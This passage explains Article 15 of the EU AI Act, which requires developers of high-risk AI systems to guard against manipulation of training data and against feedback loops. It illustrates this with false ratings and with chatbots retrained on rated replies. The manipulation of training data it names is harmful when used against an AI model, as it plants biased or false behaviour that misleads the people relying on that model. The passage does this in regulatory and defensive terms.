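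Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Once the rules for those systems take effect, developers will have to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will influence its later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. False ratings fit the first duty more closely, while a model that learns from its own replies about goblins is closer to the second. A company that screened job applicants with a chatbot and retrained it on recruiters' ratings would probably have both duties. A company that retrained a general chatbot on ratings of its recipes usually wouldn't have either duty under this article.
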